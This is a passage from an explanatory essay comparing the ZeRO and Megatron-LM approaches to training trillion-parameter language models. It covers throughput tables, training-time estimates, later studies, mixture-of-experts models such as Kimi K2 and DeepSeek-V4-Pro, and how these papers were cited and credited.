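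The 52% counts all the arithmetic the GPUs did, including activation recomputation. Recomputation accounts for two of the eight operations per parameter per token, so only three of every four operations would be necessary with unlimited memory. Excluding recomputation, each GPU did about 122 teraFLOP/s of useful work, or 39% of peak. More recent papers often leave recomputation out, so 39% is the fairer comparison with their figures.

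Narayanan and colleagues report that the earlier DeepSpeed run reached 36% of peak. They attribute their advantage over it to the fused operations, the better schedule, newer GPUs with faster links, and using more GPUs. They warn that slower links between nodes would make the same software perform worse.

### How long would training take?

The paper turns these speeds into a simple estimate:

time ≈ 8TP / (nX)

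T is the number of tokens in the training data, P the number of parameters, n the number of GPUs, and X the measured operations per second on each GPU. The 8 is the number of operations per parameter per token, including recomputation.

Narayanan and colleagues assume 450 billion training tokens for the trillion-parameter model. Training then takes 8 × 450 billion × 1.008 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴, operations. At 502 petaFLOP/s, that is about 7.2 million seconds, or 84 days, divided into about 71,500 steps of about 100 seconds each. By the same formula, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s.

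These are projections from timed training steps, on the assumption that nothing breaks for three months. Saving progress would add little time, because the trillion-parameter model's saved state is 13.8 TB and takes less than a minute to write at the measured 273 GB per second.

### The test against ZeRO stage 3

The team also compared PTD-P with ZeRO stage 3. They kept each model's total batch size the same as they added GPUs, with one exception at 530 billion parameters. Speeds are in teraFLOP/s per GPU.

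| Model | GPUs | ZeRO: sequences per GPU | ZeRO stage 3 | PTD-P | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 384 | 4 | 144 | 153 | 1.06 |
| 175 billion | 768 | 2 | 88 | 149 | 1.69 |
| 175 billion | 1,536 | 1 | 44 | 141 | 3.2 |
| 530 billion | 640 (ZeRO), 560 (PTD-P) | 4 | 138 | 171 | 1.24 |
| 530 billion | 1,120 | 2 | 98 | 167 | 1.70 |
| 530 billion | 2,240 | 1 | 48 | 159 | 3.3 |

PTD-P was only 6% and 24% faster than ZeRO at the smallest GPU counts. It was about 70% faster when the number of GPUs roughly doubled, and more than three times as fast after another doubling. The 24% comparison is slightly uneven because ZeRO ran out of memory on 560 GPUs and had to use 640 with a larger batch.

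ZeRO fell behind because the batch size was fixed. Under stage 3, a GPU has to collect all the parameters whether it processes four sequences or one. For the 175-billion-parameter model, collecting the parameters and exchanging the gradients moves about a terabyte of data per GPU in every step. Going from four sequences to one cuts each GPU's computation to a quarter but leaves its communication unchanged, so less of the communication can overlap with computation. The speeds imply that a step took about 65 seconds on both 768 and 1,536 GPUs, so doubling the number of GPUs did not make training faster.

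A fixed batch size also hurts PTD-P, but less. Its 175-billion-parameter runs split the model over 96 GPUs, in 12 pipeline stages of eight GPUs each, with tensor parallelism within each stage. As the number of copies of the model rose from 4 to 16, the number of microbatches per pipeline fell from 384 to 96. Without interleaving, the pipeline bubble would grow from about 3% to 11%.

Holding the batch size fixed was reasonable, since developers can't enlarge batches indefinitely without slowing learning. The bigger problem is that Narayanan and colleagues ran ZeRO without tensor parallelism, and they acknowledge that adding it might have improved ZeRO's scaling. With eight-way tensor parallelism inside each node, each GPU would collect only an eighth of every layer. The ZeRO team had used tensor parallelism this way in its own tests of large models.

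Each team beat a weak configuration of the other's method. Microsoft's ZeRO test ran Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism across slow links, and the Megatron-LM test ran ZeRO without any other form of parallelism, so each GPU got too small a share of the batch. We can't learn much from either result about how the two methods compare when both are well tuned.

### Later comparisons

Later tests were fairer in some respects, but each leaves something out. The largest independent one is in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), by Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. It combined FSDP, a widely used counterpart of ZeRO in the software library PyTorch, with different amounts of tensor and pipeline parallelism.

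Fernandez and colleagues found that when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with FSDP alone on more than 128 GPUs, communication no longer fully overlapped with computation. Speed per GPU fell by 37% between 128 and 2,048 H100s. Adding tensor parallelism at 2,048 GPUs raised total speed by 53%, even though the model fit in memory without it. This goes against the advice to use as little tensor and pipeline parallelism as possible. They explain that the advice came from tests with ordinary data parallelism, whose all-reduces slow down less as nodes are added than FSDP's all-gathers do. Their results favor combining FSDP and tensor parallelism over choosing one. However, their version of FSDP kept the parameters in memory between the forward and backward passes, which they describe as equivalent to ZeRO stage 2. It therefore avoided some of the communication that slowed stage 3 in 2021.

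Two studies from 2025 provide less evidence about the ranking. *veScale*, which introduces a rival system, tuned each system separately on up to 256 GPUs. Megatron-LM could split only the optimizer's values across GPUs, so it needed eight-way tensor parallelism for a 70-billion-parameter model where the others needed four-way, and it ran less efficiently. But the test left out pipeline parallelism, which is half of Megatron-LM's method for fitting large models. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues) found that tensor and pipeline parallelism together used the available bandwidth poorly on clusters of 32 to 64 GPUs, because the software didn't divide the data well before sending it. This study tested FSDP only in combination with tensor parallelism.

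The most recent comparison is Nvidia's *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026). Five of its authors also wrote the SC21 paper, but this time they argue for splitting parameters as ZeRO stage 3 does. Their system collects the parameters for each matrix multiplication separately, early enough to hide most of the delay. They tested it on a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. On 256 to 1,024 GPUs, the system ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned combination that included an interleaved pipeline, but used 29 to 48% more memory.

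Which system was faster depended on the microbatch size, much as how far ZeRO trailed in 2021 had depended on the number of sequences per GPU. On 256 GPUs with one sequence per microbatch, the pipeline reached 743 teraFLOP/s per GPU and the new system reached 601. With two, the pipeline slowed to 698 and the new system reached 944. The newer machines also join 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with eight on Selene, so the GPUs could collect most of the parameters outside the experts without using the slower network.

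The pipeline lost time mainly because its stages were unequal. The last stage had 20% more computation than the average, and the first spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting, compared with the 4.5% that the bubble formula predicts for equal stages. A better division of the layers might have narrowed the gap, and larger batches did narrow it, from 26% to 16%. Fan and colleagues still recommend adding a pipeline when the batch is large and the stages can be made equal, or when there is too little computation to hide the time spent collecting parameters.

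## Did the papers make trillion-parameter training possible?

"Training a trillion-parameter model" can mean fitting the model into memory, running training steps at a useful speed, or training the model to completion. All three papers use the word "train" for systems that had done only the first or second at that size.

| Paper | Largest model that fit | Largest model with a reported speed | Largest model trained to completion |
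|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO | over 1 trillion by calculation, 170 billion in tests | 170 billion | 17 billion |
| ZeRO-Infinity | 32 trillion | 20 trillion | none reported |
| Megatron-LM (SC21) | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | none reported |

### How long would a full run have taken?

In the ZeRO paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs, but they expected training to take more than a year. They based this estimate on BERT-Large, a Google model with 330 million parameters that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs could train in 67 minutes. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much computation per example, so training on the same number of examples would take 140 days. A larger model would probably also need more and longer examples. They concluded that training in a reasonable time would require an exaFLOP/s (1,000 petaFLOP/s) machine.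 They therefore first built only the parts of ZeRO that a model of about 100 billion parameters needed.

The Megatron-LM team reached half an exaFLOP/s on 3,072 GPUs and estimated from that speed that training would take 84 days. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's earlier trillion-parameter run, on 800 V100s, would have taken about 40 months. The newer run was about 13 times as fast. It had 3.8 times as many GPUs, each with about 2.4 times the peak speed, and the software and faster links together raised the share of peak speed achieved by a factor of 1.4. Most of the improvement from 40 months to three therefore came from a bigger and newer machine, although the software had to keep that machine busy.

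ZeRO-Infinity greatly widened the gap between the largest model a system could hold and the largest it could finish training in a reasonable time. The Megatron-LM team objected that training very large models on few GPUs could take thousands of years, which is true in an extreme case. By the team's formula for training time, a single V100 running at 40 teraFLOP/s would take about 2,850 years to train a trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens. A 16-GPU DGX-2 node, the smallest system on which ZeRO-Infinity ran a trillion parameters, would take about 180 years at the same speed per GPU.

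Using more GPUs doesn't rescue the largest models. ZeRO-Infinity ran 20 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs at 34 teraFLOP/s each. With 450 billion tokens, the formula gives

8 × 450 billion × 20 trillion / (512 × 34 trillion) ≈ 4.1 billion seconds,

or about 131 years. Even that is generous, since a model of this size would normally train on far more text.

The ZeRO-Infinity paper partly answers this objection by arguing that many users only want to fine-tune a model. By the same formula, training GPT-3 from scratch on one DGX-2 at 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU would take about 21 years, but fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take two and a half days.

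Rajbhandari and colleagues concede that fully training models with tens of trillions of parameters would need "massive leaps in compute". They consider a future cluster of 512 devices, each a hundred times as fast as a V100. If those devices ran at full speed, training the 20-trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens would still take about 230 days.

### Early use, and what it took to finish a run

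Microsoft used stages 1 and 2 of ZeRO to train Turing-NLG from start to finish, but that model had 17 billion parameters, far fewer than a trillion. The run lasted 300,000 steps at 41.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU. In May 2020, the ZeRO paper described Turing-NLG as the largest language model in the world.

Developers soon began using ZeRO and Megatron-LM together instead of choosing between them. Microsoft and Nvidia combined their software to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that they announced a month before the SC21 talks. BigScience, an international research project, used the same combination to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022. PyTorch's FSDP let developers use a version of ZeRO's stage 3 without Microsoft's DeepSpeed library.

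*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an improved version of Megatron-LM built by the Chinese company ByteDance. It splits the optimizer's values and gradients as ZeRO stage 2 does, and borrows a prefetching idea from FSDP. On 12,288 GPUs, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% of the GPUs' peak speed, compared with 41.2% for Megatron-LM at the same batch size.

Part of that gain came from changing the model and the optimizer, not from dividing the work better. In a test on 256 GPUs that added the changes one by one, efficiency rose by 17.6 percentage points, from 47.7% to 65.3%. Changing the model to run the two parts of each layer side by side and to limit how far back attention reached added 5.6 points. An optimizer that allowed a batch three times as large added another 3. Overlapping communication with computation, which is closer to what the SC papers studied,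 added 6.2.

*MegaScale* also describes failures during training, which the 84-day estimate left out. ByteDance's production run on more than 10,000 GPUs restarted over 100 times in several weeks because of them. Software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults automatically. It usually took less than 10 minutes to detect and diagnose a failure, and up to 15 more to catch up with the lost progress.

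At this scale, small delays also add up. Megatron-LM originally needed about 17 minutes to set up communication among 2,048 GPUs, so a hundred restarts would have wasted 29 hours. Some machines were consistently 10% slower than the rest and held up every step. Others drifted in and out of sync as training went on, partly because of routine memory clean-up in the software. These delays would not show up in a benchmark that times a few steps.

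### A different kind of trillion

The trillion-parameter model in the Megatron-LM paper was dense, meaning that every parameter was used to process every token. The trillion-parameter models that developers have completed in 2025 and 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, they replace the part that computes GeLU(XA)B with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores each expert for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process that token. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by the scores.

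This design lets a model's memory needs grow without a matching increase in computation. As Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains, training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, not counting recomputation. But the GPUs still have to store the parameters, gradients and optimizer values of every expert, including those not used for a given token.

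Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the difference. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes layers with 384 experts. The router picks eight of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token.

| | Dense model in the 84-day estimate | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.008 trillion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 1.008 trillion | 32.6 billion |
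| Training tokens | 450 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| Operations, without recomputation | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and need almost the same total computation, but Kimi K2's training covers 34 times as much text. A dense model of Kimi K2's size would need 32 times as much computation to train on the same text.

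Selene could in principle have done Kimi K2's computation too. At the 122 teraFLOP/s of useful work per GPU that the Megatron-LM team achieved, 3,072 A100s would have taken about 93 days. In practice it would have taken longer, because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. Still, the comparison suggests that completing trillion-parameter models depended on a change in model design as well as on faster hardware.

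Moonshot completed the training run, so Kimi K2 is a trillion-parameter model in the third sense. It poses the same memory problem as a dense trillion-parameter model, so ZeRO and pipeline parallelism remained useful, but it needs only about 3% of the computation per token.

Larger models followed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, which took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about three and a half times the 2021 estimate. In July, Moonshot AI announced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026), and says 104 billion of them are active for each token.

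### How recent developers divide the work

Mixture-of-experts models also need expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for them and gets the results back. Nvidia's report says this exchange can take up to 60% of training time if developers don't optimize it. Tensor parallelism suits the experts less well because their matrices are already small. An expert in Kimi K2 has an inner dimension of 2,048, so splitting it among eight GPUs would leave each GPU with a strip only 256 wide.

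The leading US laboratories generally don't publish how they divide their training runs, so the best evidence comes from developers of open models. Three recent reports describe quite different choices:

| | Split across data-parallel GPUs | Pipeline stages | Tensor parallelism | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | ZeRO stage 1 | 16 | none | 16-way |
| A.X K2 | similar to ZeRO stage 2 | 8 | none | 8-way |
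| K2-Horizon | ZeRO stage 3 | none | 8-way | 8-way |

Moonshot spreads one copy of Kimi K2's experts over 16 × 16 = 256 GPUs. The 16-bit parameters and 32-bit gradients take up about 6 TB, or 24 GB per GPU. With more GPUs, there are more copies of the experts, and ZeRO stage 1 splits the optimizer's values among them. With only 256 GPUs, there are no other copies to share the experts' optimizer values, so Moonshot can move some of these values to CPU memory. This lets it use the same arrangement for small experiments and the full run.

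The pipeline uses the interleaved schedule from the Megatron-LM paper. Moonshot added extra microbatches at the start so that the exchange of tokens between experts could overlap with computation. It also separated the calculation of parameter gradients from the rest of the backward pass so that this work could overlap with the pipeline's own transfers. It rejected DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule, which would have doubled the memory for parameters and gradients. To reduce the GPU memory used by activations, the system recomputes some, compresses others to eight bits, and moves the rest to CPU memory while the GPUs keep working.

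*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, also with an interleaved pipeline. The developers had used 16 pipeline stages for their previous model, but the B200's larger memory let them use eight, which reduced idle time.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a different family of models despite the similar name. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its developers use tensor and expert parallelism inside each node and ZeRO stage 3 across all the nodes, and their software has no pipeline parallelism. The Megatron-LM team ran ZeRO stage 3 alone and left a similar combination untested. *K2-Horizon* shows that stage 3 can support a large production run, but the model is well short of a trillion parameters.

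Changing the optimizer also complicated ZeRO. The original method could split the optimizer's values at any point because Adam updates each parameter separately. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use an optimizer called Muon, which stores only momentum and has to process each matrix as a whole. If a matrix is split across GPUs, they have to exchange the pieces before they can update it.

According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026), a commentary on DeepSeek's system, DeepSeek solved this by assigning dense parameters to GPUs to balance the load, which uses less than 10% extra memory. It handles the experts separately and sends their gradients in 16-bit form to halve the traffic.

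Moonshot had an easier time, partly by luck. *Dion3* (2026) points out that earlier versions of PyTorch and Megatron-LM stored the model states in long continuous blocks and divided those blocks among the GPUs. Most matrices stayed whole on one GPU, and only those split between GPUs needed an extra exchange. More recent versions no longer use this layout.

### Software, citations and credit

Nvidia has developed Megatron-LM into a library called Megatron Core, which now supports expert parallelism and FSDP alongside the original methods and can divide a layer's attention and expert parts differently. Nvidia reports 1,233 teraFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, a 685-billion-parameter model, on its GB300 systems, and says companies and researchers have used the library for models with trillions of parameters.

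The Institute of Foundation Models based its pretraining software for the model before K2-Horizon on Megatron Core, according to *K2-V2* (2025). For K2-Horizon, it extended its own framework, xLLM, to pretraining instead.

DeepSpeed joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025 and is still a common baseline for research on offloading. ZeRO's influence extends beyond DeepSpeed's users, because FSDP, Megatron Core and xLLM can also split model states across data-parallel GPUs.

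Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic publications, listed 447 citations of the SC21 Megatron-LM paper in June 2026, probably well below the true number. Crossref counts citations that it can match between registered publications, while indexes such as Google Scholar also search preprints, theses and other documents on the web. Much of the work on language models appears only as preprints. Each of the three papers exists as both a preprint and a conference paper, and an index that doesn't merge the versions splits their citations. A fair comparison of the three would require counts from one index on one date, with the versions merged.

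Citations are an imperfect record of who used ZeRO and Megatron-LM. *MegaScale* cites ZeRO as a preprint, although the conference version had appeared more than three years earlier. It also cites the 2019 Megatron-LM paper in one place and the SC21 paper in another, while referring to the same software. *K2-V2* credits Megatron Core to the 2019 paper, so that credit doesn't count as a citation of the SC21 paper. Many papers also cite ZeRO or Megatron-LM as background without using either.

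A later project's use or citation of these papers does not prove that it depended on them. Google had already trained the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using its own Mesh-TensorFlow software. Narayanan and colleagues mention the model in the SC21 paper. So a developer could train a model with over a trillion parameters without Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, at least with Google's hardware and a model that used only a small share of its parameters at a time.

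The evidence for a direct contribution is strongest for Turing-NLG, which Microsoft trained with the system in the ZeRO paper. The papers also contributed to Kimi K2, but it is harder to judge how much. Its interleaved schedule comes from the Megatron-LM paper, but Google had used the idea behind ZeRO's stage 1 before ZeRO, and expert parallelism came from another Google system, GShard. Without the papers, Moonshot might have found other ways to divide the model, perhaps at a higher cost, but no experiment has measured the difference.
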